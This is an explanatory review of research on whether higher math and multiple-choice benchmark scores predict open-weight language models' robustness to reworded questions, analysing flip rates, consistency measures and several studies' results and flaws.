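# Does higher benchmark accuracy predict robustness to reworded questions across open-weight language models?

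## Clean benchmark scores, reworded questions and open-weight models

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Developers compare these models by publishing the percentage of questions each one answers correctly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. The wording of a benchmark question, including the names of any characters, stays the same for years, but users phrase their questions in their own way. A model is robust to rewording if it keeps its right answers when the wording changes. Researchers disagree about whether a higher score on the original wording predicts this robustness.

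Mathematics is convenient for testing robustness to rewording because a final answer is nearly always clearly right or wrong. Open-weight models are also convenient because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the models.

### GSM8K and MATH

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that human writers composed for OpenAI. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A model's score is the share of the 1,319 test problems it answers correctly, following the formula in *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026).

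Only the final answer is scored. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which a short script extracts the last number from the model's output and compares it with the stored answer. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning therefore gets full credit, as Cobbe's team noted.

Some of the stored answers are also wrong. One of the three sample problems in the founding paper concerns a party for six. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda; three people drink three each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. That leaves 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) = 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so a model that answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of the problems were seriously flawed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and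 colleagues, 2025) found a higher share of faulty problems in a sample of 300, removing 26 as badly written and correcting the answer to one more.

MATH is the harder set. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. An easy one gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to count the different pairs he could choose. (There are seven: two yellows, or any of the six pairs of different colours.)

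Answers in MATH can be fractions or algebraic expressions, so scoring takes more care. In the original method, the model puts its answer in a marked box, and the grader standardises the notation and checks for an exact match. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, a page on the hardest tier, describes three graders: one that compares standardised text, one that recognises 5/2 and 2.5 as the same quantity, and a second language model that judges whether two answers agree. Under Epoch's rules, an answer in the wrong format scores zero even if it is mathematically correct. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, traced some apparent failures of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on GSM8K and MATH to outputs with no final answer that their script could extract.

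Both benchmarks were hard when they appeared. The best model that Hendrycks's team tested on MATH scored 6.9%, and the team calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%. Five years later, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) listed top-five scores of 98.2% to 99.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset. Two of the five models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, are open-weight. On GSM8K, leading models had reached about 95% by early 2025, and much of the remaining error came from flaws in the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 missed one of the 274 questions that Vendrow and colleagues kept after cleaning.

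The gap between first and fifth place on MATH-500 is one percentage point, or five questions. A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), so the difference between these two scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A gap would have to be roughly twice that to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable in this way and score close to the highest observed result.

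Saturation has left the leading models with nearly identical benchmark scores, so those scores can predict hardly anything about robustness. Useful comparisons require smaller, older or less heavily trained models, whose scores still vary, or selections of harder problems.

### Which changes count as rewordings

*Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a survey by Ahn, Verma and colleagues (2024), includes a sample problem about how much of Lily's 20 dollars is left after she spends 10 on a storybook and 2.50 on a lollipop. The answer is 7.50. Here are four altered versions.

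| Change | Altered question | Answer | Rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed characters | Omar has 20 dollars. He spends 10 on a storybook and 2.50 on a lollipop. How much does he have left? | 7.50 | Yes |
| Full rewording | A storybook costs 10 dollars and a lollipop 2.50. If Lily pays for one of each with a 20-dollar note, how much change does she get? | 7.50 | Yes |
| Changed numbers | Lily has 50 dollars. She spends 18 on a storybook and 3.75 on a lollipop. How much does she have left? | 28.25 | No |
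| Added irrelevant clause | Lily has 20 dollars. She spends 10 on a storybook of 48 pages and 2.50 on a lollipop. How much does she have left? | 7.50 | No |

All four are variants, meaning altered versions of any kind. A rewording is a variant that changes the text but keeps the quantities, the solution and the answer. Changing the numbers keeps the method but changes the arithmetic, and 50 − 21.75 is slightly harder than 20 − 12.50. A model that fails on the new numbers may have understood the question but made an arithmetic mistake.

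The added clause is a subtler case. The answer is still 7.50, but the text now contains an extra quantity, and the solver has to decide whether to use it. A reader wouldn't subtract 48 pages from 20 dollars, but if the clause says the storybook was on sale for 8 dollars last week, a careful reader might wonder which price Lily paid. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun of a much-cited test built from altered GSM8K questions, used two language models to label each added clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. A worker's unpaid days off in February are irrelevant when the question is about a later total. A clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season is ambiguous, because it gives a second weight for the same item.

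Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, distinguish four degrees of rewording: changing only the letter that stands for the unknown, changing only the setting (four dogs become four books), rewriting the whole text but keeping the letter, and rewriting everything including the letter. The numbers and the answer are meant to stay the same in all four.

Rewording a problem does not always preserve its answer, even in a published example. In the original, one dog walker has 16 dogs and another has 12, and *x* dogs pass from the second to the first. The answer is 5. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives Alice *y* of his signed copies. The question depends on the ratio of her first editions to his signed copies. The transferred dogs increase the first walker's total, but the signed copies do not increase Alice's number of first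 editions. Read literally, the new text has the answer 8, while the stored answer is still 5, so a model that solves the problem as written is marked wrong.

### Counting the failures

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in its original wording and in one rewording, with these results.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
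| 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong, with the same answer |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right in the original wording, here eight out of ten, or 80%. The *accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered questions, here 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points. A *flip* is a question the model gets right in the original wording and wrong in the rewording. There are two flips here, questions 7 and 8. *Strict accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right in every wording tested, here 60%. *Answer consistency* is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. It is 70% here because it also includes question 10, which the model gets wrong with the same answer each time.

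The *flip rate* is the number of flips divided by the total number of questions (two out of ten, 20%). The *conditional flip rate* divides the same number by the questions the model originally got right (two out of eight, 25%). The accuracy drop is smaller than either because the answer to question 9 changed from wrong to right, which offset one of the flips. With real models, the choice of measure can change which of two models looks more robust.

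### Why open-weight models, and who needs to know

Open-weight models vary widely in size and training recipe, and they often come in families. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models ranging from about 0.9 billion parameters (2.2 gigabytes) to about 375 billion (758 gigabytes). Four of the six were trained on the same text with the same recipe, so researchers can compare sizes while holding the training data constant. The team also released snapshots from every stage of training, each tagged so that anyone can reload it. This openness is unusual. Most developers of open-weight models publish the finished weights but not the training data, which makes it hard to check whether the test questions were in that data.

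A downloaded model also stays the same. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can update or withdraw the model, and then nobody outside can repeat earlier tests. Fixed weights do not guarantee identical answers, because most models pick their words partly at random. Kirtane and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some of this randomness. But anyone who has the weights can fix the settings, or run each question many times and measure how much the answers vary without any rewording.

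Open-weight models also let researchers see their working. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) relies mainly on open-weight ones because providers of closed models do not consistently release those steps. Researchers who can read the steps can often tell whether a model misread the new wording or made an arithmetic mistake.

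Whether clean scores predict robustness matters most to people who use those scores to choose a model. Akhtar's team observe that benchmarks guide decisions about which models to deploy, and anyone picking an open-weight model will probably begin with a table of results. Manik and Wang set out to make such tables fairer by running seven open models on the same questions with the same prompts. But even a fair table of clean scores covers only one wording per question. This is a practical concern in tutoring, where teachers rephrase a problem to give each student a different text of equal difficulty, and students type questions in their own words. If clean scores predict robustness, people choosing a model can rely on the table, but otherwise they need someone to test reworded questions separately.

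### Accuracy, size and release date

Clean accuracy, parameter count and release date are separate properties of a model, although they tend to rise together. On the 130 original competition-level questions in *MathRobust-LV*, Qwen3-4B scored 82% with about 4 billion parameters, while Phi-4 scored 48% with nearly 15 billion. Phi-4-reasoning, which has the same number of parameters as Phi-4 but further training in step-by-step solutions, scored 82%. QwQ-32B scored 85%, while its earlier preview version, which is the same size, scored 66%.

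A later release does not guarantee a higher score either. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 75%, while the older Qwen3-4B scored 82%. With only 130 questions, the gap could be due to chance, and the limit on output length may have cut off some of the newer model's long answers.

If a large model from 2026 handles reworded questions better than a small one from 2023, the cause could be whatever raised its accuracy, its size, or a change in training practice that did not affect the clean score. Comparing models of equal size, such as QwQ-32B and its preview, at least rules out size. Comparing saved snapshots of a single K2-Horizon model would do the same, since accuracy changes during training but the parameter count does not. The four K2-Horizon models with shared training data are better suited to isolating the effect of size.

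### Three answers

One view is that clean accuracy predicts robustness, because a model that solves more problems has learned more of the underlying mathematics and relies less on familiar phrasing. If so, the higher-scoring model is also the more robust choice.

Others hold that a model with high benchmark accuracy may not be robust to rewording, since it can earn a high score partly by recognising the benchmark's style or even its actual questions. Two models with equal scores may then differ widely on reworded questions, and only testing them on such questions will reveal the difference.

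The remaining view is that the link between accuracy and robustness is real but comes mostly from question difficulty and arithmetic. A weaker model gets many of its right answers only narrowly and could lose them on a second attempt even if the wording stayed the same. The clean score also limits what the measures can show, because a model with two right answers out of ten can lose at most two.

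## Evidence that higher-scoring models fail less often

Early evidence was mixed. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested thirteen GPT-style models on short arithmetic word problems. They found that robustness did not improve steadily with model size, but rose sharply at the Davinci versions of GPT-3, which are closed OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters.

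Stolfo and colleagues tested models on arithmetic word problems, such as one in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. They either replaced the story with another that adds the same two numbers, or kept the story and chose new numbers with the same sum, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. A robust model should keep its answer in both cases. A model that always answers "25" would too, so they also made changes that altered the correct result and checked whether the model's answer changed. The Davinci models did far better than the rest on this combined test. Accuracy on the same problems followed a similar trend, which is consistent with accuracy and robustness rising together.

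Size explained only part of the improvement. A later version of the paper adds three sizes of LLaMA, an open-weight family from Meta. Larger LLaMA models had a wider gap between how often they changed their answer when they should have and how often they changed it when they should not have. But GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, had a smaller gap than the LLaMA model with 7 billion (5.2 against 9.0 percentage points). Problem difficulty also mattered. When new numbers left the correct result the same, Davinci-003 changed its answer 17% of the time on problems with two numbers and 87% of the time on problems with three.

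### Thirty-four models on multiple-choice questions

In a large study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) compared 33 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on about 53,000 questions. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They left out GSM8K and MATH, the main maths benchmarks, because those require free-form answers.

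GPT-4o mini generated five paraphrases of each question, roughly 265,000 in all. Each model received four options per question, always in the same order, and had to reply with the number of one option. Lunardi and colleagues used the model's most probable reply each time, so random word choice did not affect the answers.

To see whether paraphrasing changed the ranking of the models, they drew 1,000 random sets of wordings for each benchmark. A set contained one version of every question, sometimes the original and sometimes a paraphrase. They ranked the models by their median score over these sets and compared the result with the ranking on the original wording, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

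τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number of pairs that swap places. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so, ignoring ties, in more than 95% of pairs the model with the higher original score also scored higher with the paraphrases mixed in.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the sampled sets, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

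Tau is high partly because the models' average scores range widely, from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points cannot reorder two models that start 30 points apart. The sampled sets also kept some questions in their original wording (about one in six, if every version was equally likely), which made the two rankings slightly more similar.

Lunardi and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models both improve on the benchmarks and become more robust, because they can generalise across phrasings and keep their correct answers. The average model gave the same answer to all six wordings on roughly 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and this consistency was +0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and +1 a perfect one. The five models they single out as highly consistent are all among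 the six most accurate.

The +0.79 correlation is probably the best statistical support for a "yes", but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only eight of the open-weight models are that large. Each model contributes six points to the correlation, one per benchmark, and some of the pattern comes from differences between benchmarks. Mistral-Large, for example, scored 94% on SciQ, a science test, and 74% on RACE, a reading test on which models were especially inconsistent. Even if every large model behaved exactly like Mistral-Large, the correlation would still be positive, because accuracy and consistency would both be higher on the easier benchmarks.

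High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in each of six wordings, it can miss at most 6 × 5% = 30% of them in at least one wording. It must therefore answer at least 70% correctly in all six. At 75% accuracy there is no such guarantee, because the errors could be spread across every question.

### Why the smaller models show the opposite pattern

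Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation between score and consistency was −0.51, which, taken at face value, means that higher-scoring small models tend to be less consistent. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat one answer because they are barely sensitive to the question's meaning, but add that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often.

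The scores of the six weakest models suggest a simpler explanation. The models are Gemma-7b-it, Falcon-7b-instruct, two BLOOM models, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Base. All six score 22% on ARC-C (a science test), 25% on HellaSwag (common sense), 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA (elementary science). On each of RACE and SciQ, their scores are within one point of each other.

Random guessing among four options would score about 25% on average. MMLU contributed nearly 19,000 questions, so the standard error would be only about 0.3 points, and 23% is far too low to be bad luck. A model that always picks the same option would score the share of questions for which that option is correct. If six models all picked that option every time, they would get identical scores, and the scores of these six are nearly identical.

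Such a model would also be perfectly consistent, since no paraphrase could change its answer. The six models supply about a quarter of the smaller group's points, and these points all have very low accuracy and, if this explanation is right, near-perfect consistency. They alone could produce a negative correlation, even if accuracy and consistency rose together among the small models that respond to the question. Stolfo's check, which requires the answer to change when the correct result changes, would have detected the problem.

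Dividing the models by size also makes it harder to see the effect of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b average 79%, higher than three of the large models, including the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse at 75%. Correlating accuracy with robustness across all the models that answer clearly above chance, regardless of size, would be a fairer test.

It is unclear how much of this applies to mathematics, because models normally write out their working there, and in the main experiment they gave only an option number. Lunardi and colleagues also tried having each model produce five chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote, but only some models could do this reliably. For most of those, accuracy improved by less than 3% on average, while consistency fell by about 7%.

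### Flips on GSM8K after small changes

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) counted flips directly by giving three open-weight models 677 GSM8K maths problems, each in its original wording and in one slightly altered version. They changed only the characters' names in 341 problems and only the way numbers were written in the other 336, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars" or "60%" to "60 percent". The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling could not have caused the flips.

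Published scores for the same three models allow a check on whether the more accurate ones flipped less. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) gives GSM8K scores from two prompts: 42.8% and 43.7% for the Mistral model, and 75.2% and 77.4% for the Llama model. Microsoft's catalogue page for the Llama model, *Meta Llama 3 8B*, lists 79.6%. The Qwen model's developers reported 91.6% in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

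| Model | Published GSM8K score | Flip rate, all pairs | Flip rate, names | Flip rate, number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 43–44% | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75–80% | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92% | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Of the three models, those with higher published scores have lower flip rates, both overall and for each kind of change. We would expect this if accuracy predicts robustness. The models are close in size, so parameter count can't explain the differences. But with only three models, flip rates unrelated to accuracy would still fall into this order one time in six.

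A more serious problem is that Mistral's flip rates are too high for its published clean accuracy. A flip requires a correct answer to the original question, so a flip rate over all pairs cannot exceed clean accuracy. Mistral's flip rate is 45.1% (305 of 677 pairs), but its clean accuracy of 42.8% implies only about 290 correct answers. The mismatch is much larger for number format, where the flip rate is 63.1% (212 of 336 pairs) and the published accuracy implies about 144 correct answers.

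The denominator appears to be all pairs, as Han and colleagues state. In a later experiment, they tried to repair the flips, and they list 305 for Mistral and 195 for Qwen, which are 45.1% and 28.8% of 677 pairs. (They list 222 for Llama, five fewer than its rate of 33.5% implies.) With that denominator, Mistral must have answered at least 63.1% of the original number-format questions correctly, about 20 points above its published score. That minimum assumes it got every altered version wrong.

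Some of the difference could come from the prompt. The test behind the 42.8% figure marks an answer wrong if it does not follow the format of the examples, so it may understate Mistral's ability. The 677 problems may also be easier than the full test set. But neither would explain the flip rates of the stronger models. If Qwen had its published accuracy on these problems, writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5" turned about 43% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Under the same assumption, the figure for Llama would be over half.

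These effects are very large for such a slight change, and a marking error may be one cause. If the script that reads the final answer removes a dollar sign but not the word "dollars", it will mark a correct answer wrong whenever the model copies the new format. Checking each model's clean accuracy on these 677 problems and a sample of the flipped answers would show whether this happened.

The results for name changes look more believable, but they also fit poorly with other results. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.0% on 100 GSM8K problems and averaged 74.6% on versions with new names and new numbers. If new names alone caused flips on 23.5% of problems, the model would have had to gain about as many correct answers as it lost. It got only 26 of the 100 original problems wrong, so it would have had to get nearly all of those right in the new versions. Kirtane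 and colleagues criticise this benchmark for changing several things at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a drop, but this model's average did not drop. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different prompts and different selections of problems.

Han's team also found that the models' internal calculations for the two wordings diverged at earlier layers when the answer flipped. Copying internal values from the original question into the model's run on the reworded one restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flips for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none of 60 for Qwen, so the method did not work best on the model with the fewest flips.

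The study is therefore weak evidence that higher benchmark accuracy predicts robustness to rewording. The three models fall in the expected order, but a marking fault could affect models differently, depending on how each one writes its answers.

### The share of correct answers lost

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of open-weight maths results, covering eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 500 problems from GSM8K and 500 from MATH-Hard, which has harder problems. A language model rewrote each problem in many ways, for example by changing the tone, renaming things or turning the text into a series of questions. A second language model discarded any version whose answer had changed. Across all the paper's benchmarks, about 20 versions per problem remained.

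Thakur and colleagues report clean accuracy and strict accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. The table shows the share of questions that the model originally answered correctly but got wrong in at least one other version. This is the difference between clean and strict accuracy, divided by clean accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K clean accuracy | Correct answers lost | MATH-Hard clean accuracy | Correct answers lost |
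|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 60% | 61.8% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 59% | 58.8% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 68% | 49.4% | 84% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 82% | 43.8% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 77% | 26.0% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 94% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 91% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 97% | 19.4% | 100% |

On GSM8K, the higher-scoring model lost a smaller share of its correct answers in 24 of the 27 pairs of models whose scores differ. On MATH-Hard, this held for every pair except the two weakest models, which tied because both lost all their correct answers. This is better evidence for a "yes" than Han's three models because it covers more models and two levels of difficulty, and every model was tested on the same altered problems.

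Model size does not explain the pattern. Granite-34B-Code is the largest of the eight and does worst on GSM8K by this measure, while Qwen2.5-7B is one of the smallest and ranks third. Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score of 48% looks wrong, because Qwen2.5-7B, an older and slightly smaller model from the same family, scored 87.6% on the same problems. Qwen3-8B's answers may have been cut short or hard for the marking model to read. The pattern holds when Qwen3-8B is left out.

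Thakur and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from these results, arguing that the best models' scores depend most on the particular wording of the questions. They measure losses as a share of all problems, and by that measure GPT-OSS-20B lost 57 points on GSM8K while Mistral-7B lost 46. But Mistral-7B started with only 48 points, so it lost almost its entire score.

The calculation counts a single failure in any version as a loss, so a model with about 20 chances to fail will look fragile even if each change does little harm. Some changes also go beyond rewording, since the method allows removing content and adding irrelevant text. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often one ordinary rewording causes a failure.

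### Graded changes to 100 problems

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 GSM8K problems in several ways, each at up to five levels of severity. For paraphrases, severity depends on how much of the text differs from the original, character by character. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed automatic checks, which included language models that judged whether the meaning was preserved.

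Only one of the four models tested, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, is open-weight. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. The study is still useful because it separates paraphrasing from other changes, while many tests mix them together. The first row of the table shows accuracy on the original problems. The other rows show accuracy on altered problems, weighted toward those that changed the most.

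| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout and formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |

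When questions were paraphrased, the most accurate model lost the least accuracy (1.5 points), the least accurate model lost the most (3.8 points), and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests that more accurate models are more robust to paraphrasing, but the differences in losses are small for a test built on 100 problems and could be due to chance. Misspellings separated the models much more clearly, with Phi-4-mini losing 25 points and o4-mini losing none.

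The ranking no longer holds when the changes add text. GPT-4o mini scores 17 points higher than Phi-4-mini on the original problems, but lower on problems with irrelevant sentences and 13 points lower on problems with extra background. Phi-4-mini does slightly better with these additions than without them. Under the definition used here, added text is not a rewording, so this does not contradict the paraphrase result. But a single robustness score that pooled paraphrases with added text would hide the difference between them.

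### Preserved rankings and smaller losses

The evidence that model rankings stay the same when questions are reworded is fairly strong, especially for models whose original scores are far apart. But stable rankings don't imply that higher-scoring models lose less accuracy. Suppose rewording lowers one model's score from 90% to 75% and another's from 70% to 65%. Their order is unchanged, and Kendall's tau for the pair is still 1, although the higher-scoring model lost three times as many points.

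*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports a small test on science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 89% on the original questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 75%. Paraphrasing lowered both scores by a similar amount, 6 to 7 points, so Qwen remained well ahead only because it had started 14 points ahead.

The original scores are a good guide to which of these two models is better, but a teacher could not have used them to predict how far accuracy would fall once students typed questions in their own words.

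## Cases where accuracy and robustness come apart

A model's benchmark score may be a poor predictor of how well it handles other wordings, because part of the score can come from familiarity with the benchmark's style. Published results seem to support this. Some small models appear less sensitive to rewording than larger models in the same family, and trivial edits have changed the order of leaderboards.

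Several of these results concern model size, though, and a small model that is robust to rewording may also be the more accurate one. A study counts against accuracy as a predictor only if it shows that the higher-scoring model lost more accuracy on reworded questions, or that models with equal scores lost very different amounts.

### Larger models that seem less robust

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, changed the names, the numbers or both in 248 GSM8K problems in nine languages. In half of the conditions, they also added an irrelevant sentence. For example, a problem about what Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs also mentions that her uncle brings her 41 apples every week. Each condition has five versions of every problem. Only the name changes count as rewording.

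The paper concludes that size does not predict robustness. In average scores over all nine languages, losses grew with size in Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, but the larger model lost less in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family.

| Model | Original | New names | New names and numbers | New names and numbers, plus irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9% | 49.4% | 37.3% | 32.1% |
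| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3% | 66.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6% | 71.7% | 59.4% | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 66.8% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.1% | 78.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The three Gemma models lost almost the same number of points between the first column and the last (16.8, 16.9 and 17.0), so their scores don't show losses growing with size. As a share of the original score, the loss falls from 34% for the smallest model to 24% for the largest.

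The point losses are equal partly because they average over languages with opposite trends. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the 4B model lost 25 points, the 12B model 21 and the 27B model 19. The order reversed in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, which have far less training text, with losses of 10, 14 and 16 points. But in some of these languages, the 4B model's accuracy was already too low to fall much. In Twi, it answered only 4.4% of the original questions correctly, whereas the 27B model fell from 18.1% to 9.4%.

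In the gpt-oss family, the larger model is more accurate and lost 8.7 points, while the smaller one lost 14.7. Gemma 3 27B also started higher than its predecessor of the same size, Gemma 2 27B (71.6% against 62.0%), and lost less accuracy (17 points against nearly 28). These comparisons within families mostly fit the view that the more accurate model holds up better. However, they provide very little evidence about the effect of rewording, because changing only the names moved none of the five averages by more than half a point.

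*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that one of the smallest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the most stable. This model activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The test used 19 problems from physics, economics, calculus and other subjects. Each problem had eight versions, including the unchanged original, a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, and versions set in an exam or a business.

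| Model | Score | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

The two columns are almost unrelated (their correlation is about +0.1), and Hermes-4-70B, with the highest score, is the second least stable. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, if the first column were accuracy. It isn't. To get the score, a small language model turns the solution and a stored reference solution into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar content. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, **a** and **b**:

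score = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The stability rate is the share of cases in which the score changes by less than 0.05 when the question changes.

Neither number depends directly on whether the final answer is right. Two solutions that are identical except for a last line giving 3 seconds or 4 would have nearly the same embedding, although at most one is correct. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference could score much lower. A model would count as stable if it repeated the same mistake in the same style, but might not if it reached the right answer by two different methods. De Zarzà's team conclude that models that look better on standard benchmarks are often less reliable under rephrasing, but they did not compare their stability rates with any benchmark score.

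The limit on output length makes the scores even harder to interpret. Each model could write at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that reasons at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Each model also ran only once per question, at a temperature of 0.7, so the text of its solution could vary between runs of the same question.

Even the study's own results give the claim about size only weak support. The larger model had the higher stability rate in the Hermes and gpt-oss families, and Qwen3 was the only family where the smaller model did better. Across 152 cases (19 problems in eight versions), the Qwen3 gap works out to 121 stable responses for the smaller model and 106 for the larger. De Zarzà and colleagues list ten pairs of models that differ significantly in robustness, and the Qwen3 pair is not among them. The largest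 falls in score came from a version that adds a contrast with another scenario, which they acknowledge does not strictly preserve the meaning.

### When the more accurate model loses more

A fairer test is to compare models by their accuracy on the original questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, the small study of science questions from the previous section, allows this comparison. When the questions were paraphrased, Qwen2.5-7B and the less accurate Mistral-7B lost about the same amount of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. On the easier ARC-Easy, Qwen fell less, from 90% to 84%, while Mistral fell from 84% to 74%.

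We'd expect Qwen to lose less on both sets if higher accuracy helped, and the two models to lose about the same if it made no difference. Qwen lost less on one set, but the losses were similar on the other. The 4-point gap on ARC-Easy is about 12 of 300 questions, and two models are too few to show whether accuracy predicts robustness.

The two models also answered different paraphrases. Mistral rewrote the questions for Qwen, and Qwen rewrote them for Mistral, so that neither model would benefit from seeing its own style. If Mistral's paraphrases were worse, Qwen had harder questions. Manual checks found that some rewrites added or dropped information, so part of each model's loss may come from these errors. Anyone repeating the test could give both models the same paraphrases, which would remove the difference in difficulty without extra work.

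*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering six open-weight models and two closed ones. The table below gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst version of each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Only one of these, MathQA, tests maths. Word-level noise includes typing errors, deleted words and stray spaces. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question.

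| Model | Paraphrasing | Word-level noise | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected the open-weight models, and the three Qwen3 models rank in order of size. Romanou's team suggest that the small effect may not reflect robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and a language model may make a question easier to read as it rewrites it.

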